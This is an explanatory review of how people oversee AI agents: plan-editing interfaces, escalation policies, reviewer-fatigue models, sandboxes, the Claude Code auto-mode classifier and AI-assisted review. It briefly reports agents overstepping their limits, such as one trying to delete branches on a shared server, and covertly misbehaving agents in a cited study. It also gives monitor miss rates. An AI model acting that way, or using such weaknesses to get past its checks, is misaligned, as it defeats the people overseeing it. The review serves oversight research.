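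Dividing the task therefore seems to make it easier to understand and change, but it is unclear whether people judge it better. Dividing the task also has drawbacks. Some Stepwise users disliked not knowing what came next. In both systems, editing an early step discarded later edits, so people avoided some changes they wanted to make. One participant felt less need to validate the result after inspecting each step, which is risky when an error lies in how two steps fit together.

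### Sharing the steps with an agent

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) puts the plan in a document that a researcher and an agent both work on. The researcher highlights a question in their notes, and the agent proposes several plans for answering it. The chosen plan becomes an editable list of steps, each with a switch that assigns it to the researcher or the agent. The agent can run its steps one at a time or continuously, but it stops at any step assigned to the researcher. The researcher can also correct a step's output before later steps use it, for example by removing irrelevant papers. If an edit means the later steps no longer make sense, Cocoa replaces them.

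Cocoa mainly makes plans easier to change. It can also reduce how much a person has to judge, because people don't have to check the agent's work on steps they do themselves. For example, the shop manager could decide which lamps count as broken and leave the agent to look up the orders, but the manager then has to do the work of deciding.

Sixteen researchers used Cocoa and a chat interface with the same underlying agent. They rated Cocoa easier to steer, with a median score of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for the chat. Median scores for ease of use were 4 for Cocoa and 4.5 for the chat, and both scored 3.5 for usefulness. Neither comparison showed a significant difference, but with only 16 participants, Cocoa could still be somewhat harder to use. Participants spent 34% of the session inspecting Cocoa's output, compared with 54% for the chat. They may have understood Cocoa's output faster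 or checked it less carefully, and counting the errors they missed would have helped to tell which.

Most people in the lab gave every step to the agent, and one said there wasn't time to do otherwise. When seven of them used Cocoa for a week on their own projects, they kept more steps for themselves, such as developing arguments and deciding what was new about an idea. *Not Just Novelty* (Long, Gero and Chilton, 2024) also found that people used a workflow differently with practice. Twelve people used a seven-step writing workflow ten times over three weeks. They needed about four sessions to become familiar with it, and then rated it 12% more useful, mainly because they got more out of editing its prompts. A single lab session may therefore underestimate what people can do with an editing tool.

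When Cocoa replanned, it sometimes removed old steps whose results people still wanted. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that planning and working with an agent can add cognitive load, and they suggest giving fewer controls to people who don't have the capacity for them.

However, more structure can make work feel easier. *JumpStarter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divided personal goals, such as moving to a new apartment, into nested subtasks and kept the relevant information with each one. Ten people reported lower mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration on the NASA-TLX questionnaire than with ChatGPT. One said that ChatGPT had required them to keep the structure in their head. Participants also rated the plans as better (5.9 out of 7, compared with 3.3), but the study had no planted errors to test their judgement.

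### Stating rules instead of editing steps

To edit a plan line by line, a reviewer has to find the lines that need changing. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *U-Define*, let people state what any acceptable plan must do and leave the system to find the violations. Someone planning a family trip to Venice would use it like this:

1. They type rules in ordinary language and mark each as hard, such as making the children wear flotation devices in the water, or soft, such as keeping a relaxing pace.
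2. A language model translates each hard rule into temporal logic, a formal language for the order and timing of events. U-Define then translates the rule back into English for the user to confirm.
3. The system writes three plans. A program called a model checker tests each plan against the hard rules, and a language model rates it from one to five stars on the soft ones.
4. The user sees which hard rules each plan breaks, then changes the rules or asks for another version.

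This makes a plan easier to judge, because the user doesn't have to reread the whole trip to find out whether it follows each hard rule. It also makes the plan easier to change, because one new rule can affect many steps. But the check is only as good as the translation. One rule required that the cook receive a snack during cooking, and the translation lost the part about cooking:

| | Formula | Meaning |
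|---|---|---|
| Correct | F(cooking ∧ snack) | At some point, the cook gets a snack while cooking |
| U-Define's translation | F(snack) | At some point, the cook gets a snack |

A plan that gives the cook a snack after dinner breaks the original rule but passes the check. The user can prevent this by noticing the missing words when the rule is translated back into English. Lee and colleagues examined 36 rules and found four translations that were missing logical connections. The model checker also works on a translation of the plan, which can contain its own errors.

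Twelve everyday users planned a trip, a wedding or a dinner party with different versions of the system. They rated the full version more useful and satisfying than one without rules, and needed fewer rounds of corrections with it. With only hard rules, they made even fewer corrections but were less satisfied, partly because each check took about three minutes and discouraged them from trying things out. Six were frustrated when the system misread a hard rule or missed a violation. They had expected strict enforcement, so even one missed violation could make them give up on the system.

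Six professionals then tried U-Define on planning tasks from their own work. They included an accountant who managed research grants and a construction superintendent with 32 years of experience. They found the list of broken rules a quick way to tell whether a plan could work, but all six struggled to remember and enter the rules. Many of the rules were habits they followed on "autopilot". They also had to explain things they expected the system to know. U-Define treated one year as 12 months when the expert meant a nine-month academic year, and it scheduled a week for installing a toilet, which usually takes a day. Some rules, such as a $3,500 budget, required arithmetic that its temporal logic couldn't express. Four of the six simplified their tasks.

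Stating rules replaces some of the work of reading a plan with the work of writing down what one knows. That may be worthwhile if the rules apply to many plans. If the shop manager spends 40 minutes entering rules that save five minutes per plan, the manager recovers that time after eight plans. The experts suggested templates and saved rules for this reason. However, the checks cover only the rules someone has entered, so a plan may pass them all and still be wrong.

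Questions from the agent can help people think of requirements they would otherwise leave out. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) tested a spreadsheet agent with a planning mode, in which the agent could ask questions and propose a plan before changing anything. In this mode, people stated 44% of their requirements in answer to questions and 14% after the agent had edited the spreadsheet. Only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first plan, and two of them edited it directly. The questions may therefore have been more useful than the editing tools. Tasks took an average of 10.4 minutes with planning mode and 8.8 minutes without it.

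### Showing only what changed

Someone who has already approved a plan could save time by reading only what has changed since then, such as the two steps out of 12 that an agent rewrote. People also miss changes when nothing draws attention to them. *ALLOY* (2025) describes a system that builds a workflow while the user demonstrates a task, and only two of 12 participants noticed the workflow changing in a side panel. The mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) had trouble telling dozens of slightly different experiments apart, and one asked for a tree of the modifications.

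*TreeWriter* (2026) shows the original text on the left and the AI's changes highlighted on the right, and applies nothing until the author confirms. Plans are harder to compare than text because a new version can reorder, renumber and reword steps without changing what they do. Six people tried an early version of *Plover* (2026), which marked the steps of a regenerated plan with labels such as "Added" and "Changed". Some found the labels inaccurate, unclear or not very useful, and one had trouble comparing the plans because the step numbers differed.

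No published experiment appears to have tested whether reviewers of AI-written plans catch more errors when they see only the changes. The refund workflow suggests they might miss some. When the manager added a photo step, an old jump ended up leading to the wrong step. A display of changed text would show the photo step but not the jump, because the jump's wording stayed the same. Software could also highlight every step that depends on a changed one, but only where it can detect the dependency. One participant in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' study similarly wanted to see which parts an edit would invalidate.

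A display of changes also depends on the last approval having been careful. If the manager approved the first version without reading it, they won't see its errors in any later review. This matters for workflows that people reuse. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) tested a system that turns an agent's finished run into an editable workflow, with 20 regular users of agents. They tended to prefer reusing the workflow when they needed only small changes. Those are also the cases in which a display of changes would let reviewers skip the most reading.

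### One plan in three views

Suppose the shop discovers a dangerous fault in a batch of lamps it sold in March. The manager asks an agent to refund everyone who bought one, get the lamps back, warn customers to stop using them, and refund nobody twice. The agent proposes a plan with 12 steps:

1. List every order that includes the lamp.
2. Keep only the orders from the March batch.
3. Find each customer's email address.
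4. Write an email that apologises and offers a refund.
5. Attach a prepaid return label.
6. Send the email.
7. Look up the lamp's price.
8. Refund that amount to each customer's card.
9. Email each customer a receipt.
10. Record each lamp that comes back.
11. Remove orders that have already had a refund.
12. Send the manager a report.

As a nested outline with its groups closed, the same plan has four lines:

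- Find the orders (steps 1–3)
- Contact the customers (steps 4–6)
- Pay the refunds (steps 7–9)
- Receive the lamps and close the orders (steps 10–12)

The agent could also compare the plan with the manager's request and list its own assumptions:

| Requirement or assumption | Status |
|---|---|
| Refund everyone who bought a lamp from the March batch | Met (steps 1, 2 and 8) |
| Get the lamps back | Met (steps 5 and 10) |
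| Refund nobody twice | Met (step 11) |
| Warn customers to stop using the lamp | No step found |
| Assumption: every customer paid the current price | Not checked |

The plan has four errors. It checks for earlier refunds only after paying everyone, contains no safety warning, and uses today's price although the lamp was on sale in March. It also pays customers before the shop gets their lamps back, which breaks a shop rule that the manager didn't think to mention.

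| Error | Flat list | Closed outline | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for earlier refunds comes too late | Exposed by steps 8 and 11 | Hidden inside two groups | Hidden by the word "Met" |
| No safety warning | Hidden, because nothing marks the gap | Hidden | Exposed |
| Wrong price | Hidden by the vague wording of step 7 | Hidden | Exposed, if the agent recognises its assumption |
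| Refund before return | Exposed by steps 8 and 10 | Exposed by the order of the groups | Hidden, because the manager never stated the rule |

"Exposed" here means only that the information is on the screen, so the manager could still read steps 8 and 11 without noticing the conflict. The outline is the quickest to read and shows the overall order most clearly, but it has the usual limits of nesting and hides three of the four errors. The flat list and the list of requirements together expose all four, but reading both is more work than reading the 12 steps alone.

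### When confidence rises faster than accuracy

Showing "Met" beside the rule against double refunds is worse than showing nothing, because it gives the manager a reason not to check. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw signs of this with ticked requirements, which seemed to raise people's confidence in wrong answers without helping them find more errors. In Kazemitabaar and colleagues' study, participants likewise found verification easier but did not clearly miss fewer errors.

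The cost-benefit account of checking may explain how this could happen. A clearer display makes checking easier, which should lead people to check more. But if its tidiness also convinces reviewers that errors are rare, checking will seem less worthwhile and they may skip it, even though it is easier.

A display may do less harm if it shows facts instead of verdicts. In the lamp plan, "checked in step 11, after payment in step 8" would be more useful than "Met". Lee and colleagues recommend listing exactly which rules a plan breaks and avoiding overall ratings, partly because one participant saw a plan get five stars for its soft preferences even though it broke hard rules.

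### Making people think before they accept

Another approach is to make approval slightly harder with a cognitive forcing function, a prompt or other obstacle that makes people think before they can continue. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two such prompts, mainly to help people judge AI-written plans.

| Group | What people had to do | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | Click "Proceed" | 60 |
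| Assumptions | Identify what the AI had assumed in at least one step | 45 |
| WhatIf | Choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed | 50 |
| Both | Answer the Assumptions prompt, then the WhatIf prompt | 59 |

The 214 participants each reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. GPT-4o had produced the plans and drafts in advance, so everyone saw the same ones. Three plans had a planted error: an incorrect step, a missing step or several irrelevant steps. The drafts repeated these errors. People rated how ready the work was, answered their group's prompt, rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers counted accepting flawed work as overreliance.

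Overreliance was lowest in the Assumptions group and highest in the WhatIf group. The difference between them was significant, but neither group differed significantly from the people who had no prompt. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the Assumptions prompt reduced overreliance, but this comparison shows only that it did better than the WhatIf prompt, which may have increased overreliance. The size of the reported effect implies that the test treated 95 people's reviews of three flawed plans as about 285 independent results. Reviews by the same person are probably similar, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

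A second analysis, which accounted for these repeated reviews, gave the opposite result. The odds of accurate feedback in the Assumptions group were 0.45 times those in the group with no prompt. But in this analysis, people also did better on flawed plans than on sound ones, the reverse of the raw results, even though everyone had reviewed both kinds. This could be because the researchers accidentally reversed accurate and inaccurate feedback in the analysis. If so, its result would favour the Assumptions prompt.

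People rated the combined prompts as more helpful than either prompt alone, even though the combination didn't significantly reduce overreliance.

The prompts also made no significant difference to overall cognitive load, which people rated on five of the NASA-TLX scales (H = 2.99, p = 0.39). *H* measures how far the groups' rankings differ. If the prompts had no effect on load, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 39% of the time. That isn't evidence that the prompts cost nothing, because the study could easily have missed a small increase. A simpler comparison between the Assumptions group and the group with no prompt gives an idea of how easily. If each person counts once, the standard error of the difference, in standard deviations, is:

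√(1/45 + 1/60) ≈ 0.20

The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% threshold only if the true difference were at least about 0.55 standard deviations. It would miss a real increase of 0.3 standard deviations about two times in three. To show that any extra load is negligible, researchers would have to decide in advance how much is acceptable and then show that the plausible range for the increase stays below that limit.

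The overall ratings may also have understated the mental effort the prompts required, because most of the tasks involved reading a long source text and a draft of several hundred words. When people rated only the prompts, they found the combination significantly more demanding than the Assumptions prompt alone. In separate interviews with 12 people, one said the WhatIf prompt took more mental work than expected, and another said it interrupted their thinking.

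People did only five tasks, so they had little time to start clicking through the prompts out of habit, as they do with approval prompts. A prompt that takes one easy minute might also barely affect the load ratings, but a reviewer answering it for 60 plans a day would spend an hour on it.

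## Reducing how much reaches a human reviewer

If only six of those 60 plans needed a person's judgement, the reviewer would spend six minutes a day on the prompt instead of an hour. Many measures work by reducing the number of decisions that reach a person and leaving the rest to a rule, a test, another model or nobody.

### Escalation by risk and reversibility

Escalation means sending a decision to a person instead of letting the system proceed. A sensible policy escalates decisions when a mistake would be costly and hard to undo. As Mozannar and colleagues explain, the developers of Magentic-UI label each type of action by whether the user could undo it:

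- Never irreversible, such as scrolling: the action runs immediately.
- Always irreversible, such as uploading a file: the user must approve it.
- Maybe irreversible, such as clicking a button: a language model decides whether to ask the user.

The "maybe" label matters most, because a click can close a cookie notice or buy a sofa.

Users disagreed about how often Magentic-UI should require their approval. Of the 12 people in the study, six saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while two preferred more approvals than strictly necessary. Those who commented on payments, emails and subscriptions wanted to approve them. Three found it excessive to approve a change of plan they had just requested.

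Jarmak describes a 2025 experiment by Kale and colleagues on agents that misbehaved covertly. With a false-alarm rate of 1% on harmless cases, sending people only the cases an automated monitor had flagged raised the detection rate by about 15% compared with blanket oversight. A 1% false-alarm rate would still produce 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions.

Jarmak recommends that each escalation include what is at stake, a question the person can answer in one line, the options, a recommendation and the reason the system can't decide. For example, an agent could tell a shop manager that a customer paid $90 for a lamp but the refund is $900, and ask which amount to pay. Jarmak uses this format with agents but hasn't measured whether it saves attention or catches more errors. The system's recommendation could also encourage the manager to agree without thinking.

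### How much occasional help adds

Mozannar and colleagues tested whether an agent can benefit from help without asking for it often. They gave the agent, Magentic-UI, 162 questions from the GAIA benchmark, which can require browsing the web, reading files and writing code. A language model simulated the user.

| | Tasks completed | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| No user | 30.3% | – |
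| Simulated user with a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| Simulated user with extra information about the task | 51.9% | 10% |

The extra information included a human-written plan for solving the task. With this simulated user, the agent completed about 35 more tasks but asked for help in only about 16, so occasional help can't explain the whole improvement. The simulated user also commented on the agent's plan at the start, and it supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks.

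A simulated user never gets tired or distracted, and few real users have a written solution. Because real users can also step in without being asked, Mozannar and colleagues consider the results a lower bound on the value of human feedback. The agents used GPT-4o, which is far behind current models. Even with the better-informed user, the agents failed almost half of the tasks while rarely asking for help, so an agent that asks few questions isn't necessarily asking when it should.

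### A model of a reviewer who tires

How much to escalate also depends on how many requests a person can judge well. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan models a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a capacity of *C* requests and then declines. The reviewer's reliability on request number ℓ is:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

If *C* is 25, reliability is still 1.0 at the 25th request. The 45th request is 20 past capacity, so reliability has fallen to 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6. It reaches 0.2 at the 65th request and stays there.

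Turan applied this formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. Turan had labelled 42 of them safe and the other 83 as needing approval or blocking. A language model helped score the risk of each action, and those above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer. When more actions went to the reviewer, the automated guard let fewer dangerous ones through, but the reviewer became less reliable and missed more.

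| Capacity (*C*) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at the best share | Dangerous actions missed if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the simulation, escalating 64% to 72% of actions worked better than escalating all of them. This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. If the reviewer never tired, escalating everything would be best. About two-thirds of the actions in the set were dangerous, so the best share to escalate would probably be much lower for an agent whose actions are nearly all harmless.

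The model is also optimistic, because fresh reviewers make no mistakes in it, unlike the testers in Anthropic's study.

People may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan had a language model label the same actions in three different reviewer roles. It labeled 45 actions safe as the cautious reviewer and 87 as the pragmatic one.

Fatigue in this model depends only on the number of requests each person reviews, so dividing them among several reviewers solves the problem. Five people who can each handle 25 requests could review all 125 actions without an error. Real reviewers would still make mistakes, but the example shows why the number of requests per person may matter more than the total.

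### Sandboxes, undo and grouped review

An agent needs fewer approvals when its mistakes can't do much damage. One way to limit the damage is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and websites it can reach. In a sandbox, the shop's agent could calculate refunds but not pay them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) lists a sandbox for Claude Code that reduces permission prompts by isolating commands from the network and most of the user's files. According to Anthropic, sandboxes are safe but take a lot of maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation.

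When actions can be undone, the agent can act first and mistakes can be corrected afterwards. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests approval systems for coding agents in a setup that rolls back a blocked command and tells the agent why. This works for files, but nobody can roll back an email that a customer has read. The shop could hold each email for an hour before sending it, to give the manager time to cancel it.

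Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then reviewing the changes together. Two of the people who tried Magentic-UI similarly wanted it to ask several questions in one interruption. If the manager sees 40 refunds in one list, sorted by amount, the $900 refund for a $90 lamp is at the top. The list can also show that one customer appears twice, which separate approval prompts might not reveal. However, the manager can approve all 40 with one careless click. Grouping approvals also works only if the agent can wait for approval or undo what it has done.

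### Tests and fixed rules

Some checks don't need human judgement. Jarmak recommends using the simplest mechanism that can do each check, with fixed rules for exact violations and language models for questions that depend on context. A rule that no refund may exceed the price paid would stop the $900 refund however tired the manager was.

Tests can check more complicated behaviour, but passing them shows only that the system worked in the cases they covered. If an agent writes both the refund code and its tests, it may build the same mistaken return period into both. Generating more tests may not reveal the mistake. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports that checking a faulty AI-written test against further generated tests did not reliably show that it was faulty.

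A written specification gives an automated reviewer something to compare the work with. In small experiments reported in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers looked for planted bugs in sets of five Python functions. They caught anywhere from none to all of the bugs, depending on how obscure the subject was and which company's model did the reviewing. Similarly, a model can't check work against the shop's policy of refunding broken lamps after 30 days unless someone has written that policy down.

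### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's approval prompts with automatic decisions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), recent versions start in auto mode on every plan. Anthropic describes three levels of checking:

1. Claude Code allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and actions that match a narrow rule the user has set.
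2. It allows edits to files inside the project folder, because developers can review these later in the project's history.
3. A classifier, which is a language model separate from the agent, judges everything else, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision about whether to block an action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it decides to block, it checks the action again with more detailed reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, the second check cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but the share of real overreaches missed rose from 6.6% to 17%.

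The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. It checks for actions that are destructive or irreversible, affect things outside the user's own environment, or go beyond what the user authorised. In one incident, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of a project's code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

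When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly flagged the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to tidy up a pull request doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

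Blocking dangerous actions doesn't ensure that the work is correct. If an agent changes the return period in the shop's refund code from 30 days to 14, the edit never reaches the classifier because it is inside the project folder. Booking the shuttle for the wrong day isn't destructive either. Someone still has to review the finished work, and there may be more of it. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, although productive developers may be more likely to turn it on.

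Anthropic can reply that its testers stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did. Willison wants to limit the damage from the 11% that the classifier missed by finding ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

Anthropic reports in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. It also describes users who make exceptions for riskier work. An engineer at Gusto checks each action by hand when Claude works on production infrastructure, and a manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product, so they may not be typical. Longer runs may worsen the out-of-the-loop problem.

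### AI assistance for reviewers

AI can also help people with the decisions that still reach them. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied debt cases in Los Angeles in which the defendant never responded. Court attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each case, checking more than a dozen legal requirements against files that average about 55 pages. The researchers built an assistant that suggests whether a case meets each requirement and highlights the supporting passages in the files.

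In a controlled study of 66 law students, those who used the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. The gains were largest for requirements that took a lot of searching, where errors fell by up to 62%. The law already specified what to check, whereas an assistant that reviews an agent's plan may also have to work out what the requirements are.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) combined assistance with selective escalation. An AI fact-checker judged 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model, and people judged only the 280 on which the fact-checker was least confident.

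| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 escalated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% correct | 60.5% correct |
| People alone (majority vote) | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 using evidence the AI had found | 91.3% | 84.5% |

People were less accurate on the escalated sentences than on the full set. They had fewer decisions to make, but harder ones, so a reviewer who receives a tenth of the cases may have more than a tenth of the work.

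The evidence in the last row consisted of search results and quotations. When the assistant also showed its reasoning and verdict, people did worse on sentences it had judged incorrectly. Among a more practised group of raters, the evidence no longer clearly helped, and showing the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

A broader study had less encouraging results. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as recognising unsafe agent plans and deceptive answers. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and the AI was right 65.3% of the time. The groups and the AI often made different mistakes, so always choosing the right answer when they disagreed would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. But the automatic methods for choosing between them did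 slightly worse on average than using the better of the two alone.

People's judgements were also closer to the AI's when they had assistance. When people saw three possible answers from a model, their accuracy on questions the AI got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. On detailed unsafe plans, it fell from 89.7% to 81.2%. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove the assistance caused the change. Still, the assistants that helped in the other two studies pointed people to evidence in the original sources, while this one mainly gave them answers to choose from.

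Studies of code review show that AI reviewers can find more problems while also creating more work:

- In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT made only 10% of the suggestions that human reviewers had made. It also raised many issues that they had not, of which about 40% were meaningful.
- *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) studied a company that introduced an AI reviewer. Developers accepted 73.8% of its comments, but the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes.
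- In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, telling an AI reviewer to look for what the existing tests didn't cover raised the number of defects it caught from 33 to 67 out of 110. False alarms on correct code rose from 16.0% to 36.7%.

Suppose a team applies that last instruction to 100 changes, five of which are defective. The AI reviewer would catch about three defects instead of one or two, but it would also flag about 35 defect-free changes instead of 15. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how quickly a person can dismiss a false alarm.

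### Training, rotation and practice

Organisations can also change who reviews, for how long and with what preparation. Mitchell and colleagues list many such remedies, along with deliberate friction in the interface, but didn't test them. Few appear to have been tested with people who oversee agents:

| Remedy | Example in the shop | Tests with agents or AI-written plans |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The manager decides on a refund before seeing the agent's amount | Ghosh and colleagues' prompts, with unclear results |
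| Planted errors | The owner adds a wrong refund to see whether the manager notices | Anthropic's study measured detection, but not whether such tests improve it |
| Training | The manager learns which mistakes agents tend to make | No known test |
| Breaks, rotation and shifts | Two employees take turns reviewing | No known test |
| Practice without AI | The manager handles some refunds by hand | No known test |
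| Separate roles | The reviewer has no target for refunds processed | No known test |

The evidence that friction helps is stronger outside work with agents. Jarmak cites an experiment with 199 people in which cognitive forcing functions reduced overreliance but explanations did not. Participants rated the most effective versions worst, and the functions mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. A company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction might therefore remove the most effective friction.

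Mitchell and colleagues argue that breaks, rotation and planted errors still work when a reviewer's judgement is slipping, because they don't rely on the reviewer to notice the decline. But they acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and employers could use the data to evaluate performance. Rotation also requires a second person who understands refunds, and a small shop may not have one.

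Regular practice takes a more predictable amount of time. If the shop pays 600 refunds a month and the manager handles one in 20 by hand, at ten minutes each, that takes five hours a month. Nobody knows whether this would be enough to preserve the manager's skill.

### Who checks the filter

A common objection to automated filtering is that it only moves the problem, because someone now has to check the filter. Looking through the actions it allowed is a poor way to check it. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the filter misses 11% of those. About one in 9,000 allowed actions would be dangerous. To have a 95% chance of finding even one, a person would have to inspect about 27,000 allowed actions, and few people could stay attentive for that long.

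Planted cases are much more efficient. Testing the filter on 200 actions known to be dangerous would measure its miss rate to within about four percentage points. The test takes the same effort whether the agent performs a thousand actions a month or a million, and a rested specialist can prepare it in advance. Checking the filter can therefore take much less work than checking every action.

However, planted cases cover only the dangers someone has thought of. Jarmak recommends that people also review samples of both flagged and unflagged cases, including the kinds the filter is most likely to get wrong. They should repeat this whenever the agent, its tools or the filter's rules change.

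Adding a second model to check the filter may help less than it seems, because both may make the same mistakes. Shi and colleagues found that the errors of two AI models correlated more closely with each other (0.60) than with people's errors (0.41). The problems a filter routinely misses also affect everyone who uses it, whereas a tired manager's oversights affect only one shop.

Filtering can also make people worse at judging the cases that reach them. Jarmak warns that reviewers who see only rare anomalies may forget what normal work looks like. The shop manager could add a few unflagged plans to the queue each day. This would provide some practice and a check on the filter, but would use some of the time the filter saved.
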